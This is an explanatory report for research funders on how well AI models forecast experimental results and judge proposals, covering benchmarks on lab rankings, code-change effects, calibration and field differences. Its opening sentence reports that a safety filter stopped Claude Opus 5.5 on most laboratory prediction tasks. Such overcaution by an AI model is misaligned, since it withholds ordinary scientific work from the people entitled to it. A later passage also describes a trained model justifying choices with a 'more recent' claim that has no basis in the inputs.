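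Opus 5.5's average covers only 44 tasks, most of them in materials science, because a safety filter stopped it on most of the others. The public tasks were also hard by design. Tu and colleagues left out experiments that followed a simple trend and chose most of the tasks partly for difficulty, judged mainly by how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in trial runs. But they did not use model scores to choose the unpublished experiments, and the results there were no better. The eleven configurations that completed at least nine of those tasks averaged between 0.21 and 0.41. Twelve of the thirteen configurations did better than random ranking, so the agents have some ability to predict new results. The study reports no human scores, so it is unknown how this ability compares with a chemist's.

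Two of the unpublished tasks resemble the battery proposal a funder might receive. Both use the same lithium salt dissolved in various single solvents. On ionic conductivity, all thirteen configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95, which is almost perfect. On the electrochemical window, the range of voltages the liquid withstands, the twelve configurations with a score ranged from -0.55 to 0.07. They averaged about -0.35, so on average their rankings were closer to reversed than to correct. One likely reason is that conductivity depends largely on familiar properties of the solvent, such as how easily it flows, while the measured window also depends on reactions at the electrode surface. The window task had only eight liquids, so chance could account for part of the result. Still, a funder that checked its model on conductivity and then trusted its voltage predictions would have made a serious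 mistake.

### More computing and the wrong quantity

Longer runs did not produce better predictions. Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at medium and at maximum effort on all 100 public tasks. At maximum effort it typically took nearly five times as long and cost about $66 per run instead of $10, but it scored 0.02 lower, a difference well within chance. The maximum-effort agent typically wrote its first complete ranking about a quarter of the way through its run, by which time the medium run would usually have ended. That first ranking was as good as the final one. The agent spent the remaining hours revising, but its revisions corrected the order of pairs of experiments no more often than random swaps would have.

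A task on eight boron-containing molecules shows how hours of calculation can go to waste. The agent had to rank the molecules by fluorescence quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed light that a molecule emits again. An excited molecule can lose its energy by emitting light, at a rate *k*ᵣ, or in other ways, at a combined rate *k*ₙ. The yield is

*k*ᵣ / (*k*ᵣ + *k*ₙ).

Suppose one molecule has *k*ᵣ = 4 and *k*ₙ = 12, and another has *k*ᵣ = 2 and *k*ₙ = 0.5. The first emits light twice as fast, but its yield is only 0.25, while the second reaches 0.8 because it loses little energy in other ways. All thirteen configurations ran quantum-chemical calculations on this task, for 4.7 to 8 hours. Four of them ranked the molecules mainly by the strength of the light-emitting transition, which determines *k*ᵣ, and scored from -0.50 to 0.17. Five ranked them by the energy losses that compete with light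 emission and scored from 0.55 to 0.88. A random order of eight items scores 0.64 or higher about one time in twenty, so the lower scores among these five could be luck, but the two groups' scores do not overlap.

In other runs that Tu and colleagues read closely, agents again calculated something convenient that did not determine the measured result. In a task on the force needed to pull 271 gels off glass, one agent ranked the gels by how strongly their ingredients stick to silica. The measured force mostly followed the gels' overall composition, and the agent scored -0.38. Sometimes the agent checked the wrong thing. One running DeepSeek's model confirmed that its software could reproduce the known position of a molecule in its binding site, declared high confidence in its prediction of the weakest binder, and scored -0.60 on a task where four other configurations scored 0.80. The same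 model also had one of the best results, scoring 0.81 for ranking eleven cell lines by how well they survived drug treatment. It did this in under 15 minutes, mainly by working out which lines depended on the protein that each drug attacks.

These explanations cover selected runs whose results were already known, so they are weaker evidence than the scores. They fit the broader finding that no method of calculation had a detectable link with success. A long technical appendix from an AI assessor is therefore a poor guide for funders to whether its verdict is right. A more useful check is to ask a specialist whether the quantity the AI calculated controls the outcome.

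The agents also made similar mistakes. Two configurations' rankings on the same task had an average correlation of 0.52 with each other, but only 0.33 with the measurements. This is partly because agents tend to predict steady trends. Where experiments differed in a number such as temperature or concentration, about a quarter of the submitted rankings rose or fell steadily with it, compared with 11% of the measured ones. In a task on six copper-gold electrodes, seven configurations submitted the same order, running from one end of the composition range to the other, and four submitted its exact reverse. The measured order was almost unrelated to composition. Averaging the configurations' rankings raised the typical score by 0.08 because some errors cancelled out, but the errors they all shared remained, which matters if many funders use similar models.

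### Predicting the effect of a change in code

Machine-learning experiments are much cheaper to run than laboratory ones, so researchers can test many ideas and measure how large each effect is. Bansal and colleagues started from working programs for eight competition tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Three AI models proposed and made 288 changes to these programs. For example, adding a second model to a text classifier and averaging the two sets of predictions cut its error from 0.432 to 0.361. Half the ideas were supposed to improve the score and half to worsen it while still sounding reasonable. Five AI models then predicted the new score from the idea, the original program, its score and the exact code change. The researchers analysed 269 ideas after dropping 19 because a run failed or a prediction was unusable.

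| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Direction right | Estimated share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so Opus 5.5's 0.49 means a correlation of 0.7. The last column estimates what a researcher would gain by running only the idea that the model ranks highest. Suppose there are ten ideas whose true effects follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). On average, the best of the ten will be 1.54 standard deviations better than the average idea. The top-ranked idea's prediction will also be about 1.54 standard deviations above the model's average prediction. With a correlation of 0.7, that idea's expected effect is 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 standard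 deviations above average, which is 70% of the best idea's expected advantage. The percentage is the same for any number of ideas.

This calculation assumes that predictions and effects follow a joint normal distribution, with the same relationship among extreme ideas as among ordinary ones. In the data, most ideas barely changed the score and a few changed it a lot, so the real gain depends on whether the model predicts the rare large effects, which it sometimes does. In a task about requests for free pizza, adding a column that showed whether the giver's username was known improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96, while Kimi K3 predicted a loss.

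The 70% is also an average over very different tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds, which by the same formula would give 97% and 62% of the best gain. GPT-6 Astra's R² fell to 0.02 for classifying leaves, which would give about 14%. The ideas were also easier to tell apart because some were meant to be harmful. If all the ideas were serious attempts at improvement, their effects would probably be closer together, and the model's top-ranked idea would be a less reliable choice. NIH reviewers also had difficulty telling applications apart when all of them were good.

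Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimate the size of changes. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. But someone choosing between ideas knows only the prediction, and when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 standard deviation, the real gain was about 0.8 on average. This figure comes from dividing Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 by its reported slope of 0.61. Scaling the predictions up to correct for underestimation would therefore make them less accurate.

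More reasoning helped here. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, though it hardly changed for the two weakest models. The laboratory results don't necessarily conflict with this, since they compared only medium and maximum effort. The tasks also differ, because a model that has the complete program can work out what a change will do, while more reasoning about a chemical reaction cannot supply a missing fact about its mechanism.

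### Choosing between two research ideas

Earlier models seemed to have little ability to predict experimental results. In 2025, Wen and colleagues gave models descriptions of two competing AI methods and asked which had performed better in published tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of pairs, and the researchers reported that other general models, including the reasoning model o3, did no better than chance. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 with a literature search was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

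The low starting figure of 52% partly reflects a strict marking rule. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. Guessing independently each time would score 25% under this rule, so the model may have some real knowledge that it applied inconsistently. A model whose choice depends on the order of the proposals is still of little use to a funder.

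Human experts also found the task hard. Of 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). The system also got 21 of 33 right when the ideas came from unpublished projects. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) then showed that a small model could learn the task. They built 11,488 pairs from public tables of test results in language processing and trained Qwen3-8B, a freely available model with 8 billion parameters. Under the same strict rule, its accuracy rose from about 20% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. However, the training and test pairs came from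 the same years, so the study did not test forecasts of future research, and the models may already have seen some of the older results.

The advantage from training shrank outside the areas the models were trained on. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the small model and GPT-5 both scored about 46%. The best trained version scored 49%, compared with 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues. The models also learned some shallow patterns. Most trained versions favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs, and one began to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent" even though the descriptions contained no dates. A funder could train a cheap assessor in this way if its field had thousands of comparable past results, but few fields outside machine learning keep such records.

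### When promising ideas meet the laboratory

Expert opinion of an idea can change a great deal once someone tries it. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about how to prompt language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers on the results. Other experts then reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

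Before the ideas were tried, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 6.00 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. After they were tried, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. Overall scores fell from 5.38 to 3.41 for AI ideas and from 4.60 to 3.97 for human ideas. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. There is much stronger evidence that scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas.

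The reviewers' comments suggest that scores fell because many reviewers had assumed before the experiments that the method would work. Afterwards they could see that it hardly beat a simple alternative, used too much computing or lacked a proper comparison. Changes to the plans explain little of the fall. In six AI projects, the researchers had replaced an expensive evaluation by human judges with an automatic one, but excluding these projects did not alter the conclusions.

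The ideas were all about prompting and came from an old model, so current models may propose better ones. The result still matters for training and testing automated assessors, because a model that perfectly matched the first reviewers would have rated the AI ideas more than a point higher for effectiveness, which the experiments did not support. Si and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after the work, so the first reviews were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well.

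### Ordering experiments and ruling them out

Forecasts that have a correlation of 0.4 or 0.7 with experimental results can be valuable to a laboratory that intends to run most of its experiments anyway. Running the most promising experiments first produces good results sooner on average, and an inaccurate forecast only delays an experiment. If the laboratory instead cancels every experiment that is predicted to do poorly, it misses the good results that the forecasts failed to predict.

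One of GPT-6 Astra's dog-breed ideas was a stronger penalty on large weights in the initial classifier, which it predicted would do harm. Opus 5.5 also predicted a loss, of 1.29 standard deviations, but the change produced a gain of 1.00. A researcher who tested ideas in Opus 5.5's ranked order would have reached this one late, while one who ran only the predicted improvements would never have tested it. If the 18% error rate in predicting direction were the same for helpful and harmful ideas, cancelling every predicted loss would discard 18 of every 100 helpful ideas.

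Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, found a similar contrast when they asked models to forecast the training of other AI models. The forecaster saw the settings and the first 20% of a training run and predicted the rest. When the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to choose one run to continue from each group of related runs, the chosen runs finished very close to the best. This method also used 34% to 43% less computing than the usual approach of continuing the current leaders. But no method, including the language models, could reliably identify in advance which runs would fail.

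Feedback makes imperfect forecasts more useful. In Jaffe and Sherburn's main test, models chose machine-learning experiments one after another and saw each result before choosing the next. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. A poor guess by such a system uses up one experiment, and the result improves its next choice, but a grant committee gets no result from a project it rejects.

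The laboratory rankings give even less support for rejecting proposals, because they contain no cut-off. Researchers ran and measured every experiment in them, so even a perfect ranking would not show whether the lowest one was impossible or just less good than the rest. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help researchers decide which experiments to run first but cannot replace running them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which introduces a biology benchmark called EDB-Bio, gives a similar warning about its own models. To reject proposals on a low forecast alone, a funder would need to know how often projects with such forecasts succeed, and it can learn this only by funding some of them.

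## Whether a model's stated confidence can be relied on

A model that makes many mistakes can still save a funder a great deal of work if its stated confidence shows where mistakes are likely. Suppose a model correctly judges 800 of 1,000 proposals. It reports high confidence in 600 of its verdicts, and 570 of those are right. The funder could accept the 600 and pass the other 400 to human reviewers, which would cut the reviewing by 60% and leave 30 errors among the accepted verdicts. If the model's stated confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, those 600 verdicts would contain about 120 errors.

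A model's stated confidence also has to refer to something definite. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) makes this point about AI agents in science, and argues for tying confidence to an explicit rule for when to act, seek help or gather more evidence. A funder's model might state the chance that a project will succeed or its confidence in its own verdict, and the two numbers can be very different. For example, a 3% chance of success implies high confidence in a verdict to reject. The cases that need human review are therefore those with a chance of success near the funder's cut-off, wherever that is.

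Models seem to act on the confidence they state. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence predicted whether a model would decline to answer. But a model can act consistently on its confidence and still decline the wrong questions, so someone has to check its confidence against results.

### High confidence in wrong predictions

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, made this check on 405 experiments from papers that appeared after March 2025. The tasks cover 33 subfields, with half in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. The researchers tested 15 models:

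- OpenAI's o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro
- Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B
- Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 235B
- DeepSeek v3

None of the models could search the web, and all are older than today's leading models. They predicted between 14% and 26% of the outcomes correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts.

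These scores are low partly because the marking was strict. About 40% of the tasks are multiple choice, 28% require a number and 32% require a written answer. A number counts as correct only if it falls within a set range. For a task on how far the output of a lithium niobate light modulator drifts over 16 minutes, that range is 7.2 to 8.8 decibels. A written answer must satisfy every point on a marking list. The list for a task on how dopamine helps mice to lose a learned fear has seven points, so an answer that covered only six would be marked wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% on multiple choice, 13% on numbers and 22% on written answers. The experts scored 27%, 9% and 22%, so their multiple-choice score was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

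Experts also compiled background facts for each task, mostly from earlier papers. Giving the models these facts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. The facts helped even when they were not new to the model, perhaps because they highlighted what mattered. Background that the models wrote themselves usually lowered accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 23% with no background, 27% with the experts' facts and 19% with its own. Its average confidence was about 4.1 out of 5 in all three conditions, so a funder who saw only the confidence could not have told which set of answers was most accurate.

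Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they rated impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

Sehwag and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They describe the result as poor calibration, which *CALIBER* (2026) treats as a different property. A rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability, so their test did not measure calibration. A model that reported 20% confidence on every SciPredict task would look almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help readers decide which answers to check.

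The flat 20% is also an average over models that behaved quite differently. Gemini 3 Pro rated its confidence 4 or 5 on nearly every task, and was right on 25% of the answers it rated 4 and 26% of those it rated 5. Claude Opus 4.5 used more of the scale. When given the experts' background facts, it was right on 18% of the answers it rated 2, 33% of those it rated 4 and 35% of the few it rated 5. Some of this difference comes from the question format, because Opus 4.5 was much less confident about numerical questions, which were the hardest. Its confidence was somewhat informative, but a funder that acted only on its confident answers would still have been wrong about two times out of three.

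### How fair the comparison with experts is

The experts' 80% accuracy on the tasks they rated most predictable is impressive, but it can cover no more than about 100 tasks, because they got only 82 of the 405 right in total. The group may also have been small, since the published percentages for qualifications and fields would fit as few as 39 people. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched experts to tasks by specialism, but their list of specialisms for the optics tasks includes zoology, so the matching was sometimes loose.

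The experts may also have had more information than the models. One question was about a measurement from collisions of gold nuclei at the STAR particle experiment. The expert answered 0.4, citing a paper that reported about that value from an earlier phase of the same experiment. This was at the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and the expert rated the outcome very predictable. Finding the result of a nearly identical experiment is a good reason to be confident, but a model without web search can use such a result only if it recalls the paper.

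Access to papers probably does not explain the whole difference, because the models, which could not look anything up, were also more accurate on the tasks that experts rated predictable. The experts seem to have recognised, at least some of the time, which outcomes follow from established principles. A funder could therefore ask a specialist how predictable a result is before relying on a model's prediction of it.

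### Good rankings with probabilities that are too low

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* found a different fault in two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In its benchmark, EDB-Bio, a model reads a biological hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments, most of them related to the hypothesis. It then states the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug increases a certain gene's activity in a line of cancer cells. Others concern genes that cancer cells need to grow, and genetic variants that influence human traits. The benchmark has 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing, and half are true.

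| Forecaster | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, best version | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores (average squared errors, where lower is better) were slightly worse than the score from always answering 50%. Their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 25 percentage points on average.

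A simple example shows how a forecaster can rank well and score badly. Take 100 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. A forecaster gives 30% to every true one and 10% to every false one. The ranking is perfect, so discrimination is 1. The squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 for each true hypothesis and 0.1² = 0.01 for each false one, and the average is

(50 × 0.49 + 50 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.25,

which is exactly the score for always saying 50%.

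If the hypotheses were proposals and a funder approved any that were given at least a 50% chance of success, it would reject all 100, including the 50 that would have worked. A 20% cut-off would select exactly those 50. A second forecaster, who gives 90% to the true hypotheses and 70% to the false ones, also ranks them perfectly and also scores 0.25, but the 50% cut-off would then approve all 100. Both sets of forecasts fully separate the true hypotheses from the false ones, but a funder that uses a fixed 50% cut-off doesn't benefit from this.

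The researchers call Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol underconfident because the models gave hypotheses too low a probability of being true. The word more often describes a different fault, which is making forecasts too close to 50%. If a model assigns a 10% probability to hypotheses that turn out true 35% of the time, it is too confident in rejecting them, and an applicant would reasonably call that overconfidence.

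One likely cause of the poor calibration is that the models started from a low probability that any given hypothesis was true. That would suit the original data, where only about 9% of drug measurements show a significant effect and cancer cells depend on the gene in about 10% of gene and cell-line pairs. But the benchmark's designers selected cases so that half were true. Opus 5's probabilities were off by only 8 points on average in the genetics part, which draws on a catalogue of mostly positive findings, compared with 33 points for the drug hypotheses. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration modestly but made their rankings worse, so the low starting point is probably not the whole explanation.

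A funder could run into the same problem if its applicants' success rate differs from the one built into the model's estimates. Suppose those estimates are based on a 10% success rate, but 50% of projects in the field succeed. The true odds of success are 1 to 1, while the estimates are based on odds of 1 to 9, so the model's odds need to be multiplied by nine. This correction turns a stated 10% into 50% and a stated 25% into 75%.

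The models also changed their probabilities too much in response to single results. The researchers revealed the evidence one result at a time and compared each change in probability with how often the hypotheses then turned out to be true. For example, if a result should raise a probability from 50% to 60%, the odds should rise from 1 to 1.5. A model that reacts twice as strongly on a logarithmic scale would raise them to 1.5² = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. Alibaba's Qwen3, answering without reasoning first, reacted about eight times too strongly. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less. The measurement somewhat exaggerates the problem because each probability came from a single run, and random variation between runs looks like overreaction. Even so, one striking preliminary result in a proposal could plausibly move a model's score further than it should.

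### Correcting the probabilities

If a model's probabilities are wrong in a consistent way, a funder can adjust them afterwards. This is called recalibration. The researchers used a common method that converts a stated probability *p* into a corrected one, *q*, with two numbers estimated from past cases:

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*

The number *b* moves all the probabilities up or down, and *a* spreads them out or pulls them together. The correction for a ninefold error in the odds is *a* = 1 and *b* = ln 9, or about 2.2. After recalibration, Opus 5's Brier score improved from 0.277 to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.288 to 0.206. Their rankings hardly changed, because the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order. The method needs known outcomes from the same kind of work, which a funder entering a new field will not have.

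The other remedy is to train the model to state better probabilities. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3, which they named Ibis0, using scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. For two of the three versions, the reward was one minus the squared error, which is highest on average when the model states the true probability. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, a model that says 70% has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one that says 90% or 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25. A reward that only counts right and wrong answers doesn't encourage honest probabilities, because a correct forecast gets the same reward at 51% as at 99%. Mule and colleagues used a right-or-wrong reward to train a small model to choose between research ideas. They think this reward made the model more decisive but less well calibrated when its confidence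 was low. On choices that did not depend on the order of the ideas, its confidence matched its accuracy well.

Training gave Ibis0 better rankings and probabilities than the much larger commercial models. The best version, which outputs a number directly instead of writing one, had a Brier score of 0.177. But its forecasts still shifted too much in response to individual results, so good forecasts overall do not guarantee a sensible response to each piece of evidence.

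The researchers then trained this version on each pair of the three areas of biology and tested it on the remaining one. It kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. In two of the three unfamiliar areas, its Brier score was still no better than it would have been if it had always answered 50%. It had apparently learned a sensible range for its probabilities without learning the new subject. The calibration result may also overstate how well the model would work for a funder, because half the hypotheses were true in every area, and a model that had learned this proportion would look well calibrated in all of them. If only 15% of a funder's applicants succeed, the same model could greatly overestimate their chances.

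### What to measure before setting a threshold

AI models can be overconfident or too cautious, depending on the model, the question and the field, so a funder cannot correct for the error with a general rule such as taking ten points off every score. Many of the SciPredict models were overconfident. Qwen 3 235B reported an average confidence of 4.7 out of 5 but got 17% of the tasks right, while Claude Opus 4.5 reported an average of 3.3 in the same test. On EDB-Bio, the newer models set their probabilities too low. The models that forecast the effects of code changes were also too cautious and underestimated the size of the effects.

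The funder needs results from its own past projects. It could give the model the original proposals, ask the same question it plans to use, and count how many projects succeeded among those that scored 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For a fair test, the projects should have finished after the model's knowledge cutoff. Each group also needs to be large. If half the projects in a group of 20 succeeded, the true rate could easily be 22 points higher or lower, and even with 100 projects the margin is about 10 points. The funder should also count how many successful projects scored below its proposed threshold, because it would have wrongly rejected them. To get these figures, it may have to fund some low-scoring proposals.

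A test of a model's stated confidence has to cover each field separately. If the probabilities are all too low by a similar amount, a funder can still use them to pick the ten best proposals in a single field, but errors that differ between fields distort comparisons across them. If a model underestimates the probabilities for drug studies by 33 points and for genetics by 8, as the average errors of Opus 5 suggest it might, a combined list will favour genetics for no scientific reason.

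Even when a model's probabilities are accurate, the right cut-off for funding depends on a project's cost and the value of success, so it need not be 50%. If a grant costs £1 million and a success would be worth £5 million, the funder gains on average from any project with more than a 20% chance of success. A human reviewer's opinion is most likely to change the decision on proposals near that cut-off.

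For some of these borderline cases, a small pilot study might be more useful than another opinion. EDB-Bio gives some support for using calibrated probabilities to choose such studies. A program used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty the most. Its first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as that of the best commercial model, which picked an experiment directly. The benefit came from the calculation, since Ibis0 had no such advantage when the researchers asked it to pick directly too.

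A rule for passing cases to people can also work better on old data than on new cases. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested one on predictions of which design would win an online experiment. A panel of AI judges voted, and the system gave an answer only when the vote was lopsided. The panel had measurable skill on the cases selected this way, although the researchers could not demonstrate any skill across all the cases. When they fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new cases, the advantage did not carry over. They also warn that the judges may agree because they share assumptions, in which case a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it appears.

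A funder should settle on a rule for when to rely on the model's stated confidence, then test it on proposals that were not used to choose the rule. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes. It also needs to send human reviewers a random sample of the proposals that the model rejected with high confidence. If reviewers see only the uncertain cases, nobody will check for good proposals among those confident rejections.

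## How accuracy differs between fields of science

A funder that supports both virology and sociology needs to know whether an assessor that works well in one field also works in the other. In the largest relevant study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had written about the scientists' own research questions. The study then compared these ratings with those from automated assessors.

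### How scientists rated AI-written hypotheses

Bao and colleagues started with 121,640 papers posted online after 2023, of which 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. A language model summarised the question behind each paper without revealing the authors' answer, and 26 models then proposed hypotheses. In one example, the question is why borrowers who are jointly responsible for a loan repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. The human hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another. Each author received five AI hypotheses, chosen to be as different as possible.

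Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist scored one hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt it. In this survey, feasibility means only that someone could design a concrete experiment to test the hypothesis. The idea that drinking two litres of soda a day improves older people's memory would score well on feasibility because it is easy to test, although it is almost certainly false. The probability rating is therefore closer to what funders mean when they ask whether an idea will work.

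AI hypotheses in social science received lower ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability than those in biology, chemistry or medicine. The differences were modest, since the averages in every field were near the middle of the scale. Social scientists were also the least willing to adopt the ideas. Among hypotheses with similar quality ratings, willingness was 0.12 points higher in biology, 0.16 higher in chemistry and 0.23 higher in medicine. Much of this gap came from senior social scientists, and the most junior researchers showed no clear difference between fields. But seniority had little effect on the quality ratings, so it does not explain why social scientists found the hypotheses less feasible.

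Scientists also favoured ideas like their own. Bao and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each AI hypothesis was to the scientist's own, on a scale where 1 means identical. For each 0.1 increase in similarity, scientists rated the hypothesis 0.23 points higher for feasibility, 0.34 points higher for probability and about 0.3 points lower for novelty. Their willingness to adopt the idea also rose by 0.13 points more than the quality ratings explained. Vanity may account for some of this, but the scientists had already done the research, and a hypothesis similar to one that their data supported is more likely to be true.

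Fewer than 5% of the 112,101 scientists invited gave usable ratings. Those who did resembled the rest in age, publications, citations and previous use of AI, though people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to reply. A larger limitation for funders is that the ratings measure how well models write hypotheses in each field, and a model that proposes poor hypotheses in sociology could still be a reasonable judge of other people's.

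### Automated assessors on the same hypotheses

Bao and colleagues gave the same rating instructions to three general-purpose models from 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality measure. The models' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and telling the models to use 1 and 9 where appropriate increased the spread (standard deviation) by only 0.33 points.

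A correlation of 0.35 is better than it sounds, because two reviewers' ratings of the same ESRC proposal correlate at about 0.2. Only the paper's author rated each hypothesis, so the survey does not show how closely a second expert would have agreed, or the highest correlation an assessor could reach.

The researchers also took pairs of hypotheses that one scientist had scored differently and checked whether each assessor preferred the one the scientist had scored higher. They included several reward models, which are trained to score text according to human preferences. They also trained their own reward model on the scientists' ratings, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

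| Assessor | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each hypothesis separately | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two directly | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Skywork, the best existing reward model on feasibility | 53% | 55% | 49% |
| Model trained on biologists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Model trained on social scientists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 64% |

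The accuracy of o4-mini Deep Research was 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it often gave both hypotheses the same score, which counted as a wrong answer. For example, if it tied on 30% of pairs and was right on 59% of the others, its accuracy would be about 41% (0.7 × 59%). Asking it directly which hypothesis was better removed the ties and raised its accuracy to 59%. However, when asked directly, the judges often changed their preferences if the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

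For a human comparison, Bao and colleagues used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one of two papers, another reviewer had the same preference 61% of the time. The trained model scored a similar 62% on feasibility, but its task was quite different. The conference reviewers gave overall scores to full papers, mostly in computer science, while the model judged the testability of short hypotheses in other fields. The model was also given the scientist's own hypotheses, so it could have learned to favour ideas that resembled them. A funder would not want an assessor acting for a reviewer to favour ideas like the reviewer's own.

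Bao and colleagues report the general models' results for all four fields combined, so their field-by-field evidence comes from the trained models. The next table shows how accurately these models judged feasibility when all were trained with the same settings.

| Field tested | Model trained on all four fields | Model trained on that field only |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 57% | 62% |
| Medicine | 66% | 60% |
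| Social science | 62% | 62% |
| Chemistry | 59% | 48% |

The model trained on all four fields predicted feasibility ratings from social scientists more accurately than those from biologists, even though AI-written hypotheses had received their lowest ratings in social science.

### AI scores for published papers in 34 fields

Data from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which senior academics grade published UK research from 1 to 4 for originality, significance and rigour, allow much broader comparisons between fields. These grades measure quality, of which feasibility is at most a small part. For *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, Thelwall and Yaghi (2024) had ChatGPT 4o-mini score the titles and abstracts of up to 200 papers in each of 34 fields. They averaged 30 scores per paper. The REF had destroyed its grades for individual papers, so they compared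 each paper's average score with the average grade of the department that had submitted it.

The correlation was 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, 0.08 in philosophy and -0.12 in clinical medicine. It was generally weakest in the arts and humanities. The differences between fields are probably smaller than these figures suggest. Thelwall and Yaghi used papers from only the highest- and lowest-scoring departments, and the gap between the two groups' average grades ranged from 0.27 points in one field to 1.67 in psychology. A wider gap makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

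The psychology papers also differed in subject. Those from the top department, at Imperial College London, were mostly neuroscience, such as a study of nerve regrowth in rodents with spinal injuries. The lowest-scoring departments submitted work such as interviews with psychotherapists about working remotely during the pandemic. The model may have scored laboratory science above social science regardless of the quality of the work in either.

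A larger study, *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (Thelwall, 2025), avoided the extreme sample by including 104,187 papers from departments of every standard. The average correlation between a model's scores and departmental average grades was 0.29 for ChatGPT 4o, 0.25 for ChatGPT 4o-mini and 0.24 for Google's Gemma 3. Departmental averages are a rough substitute for a paper's own grade, so the true correlations are probably higher. Gemma 3's correlation was positive in all 34 fields, including clinical medicine, which suggests that the earlier negative result came partly from the sample or the model. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) has since extended the comparison to ChatGPT-5 mini.

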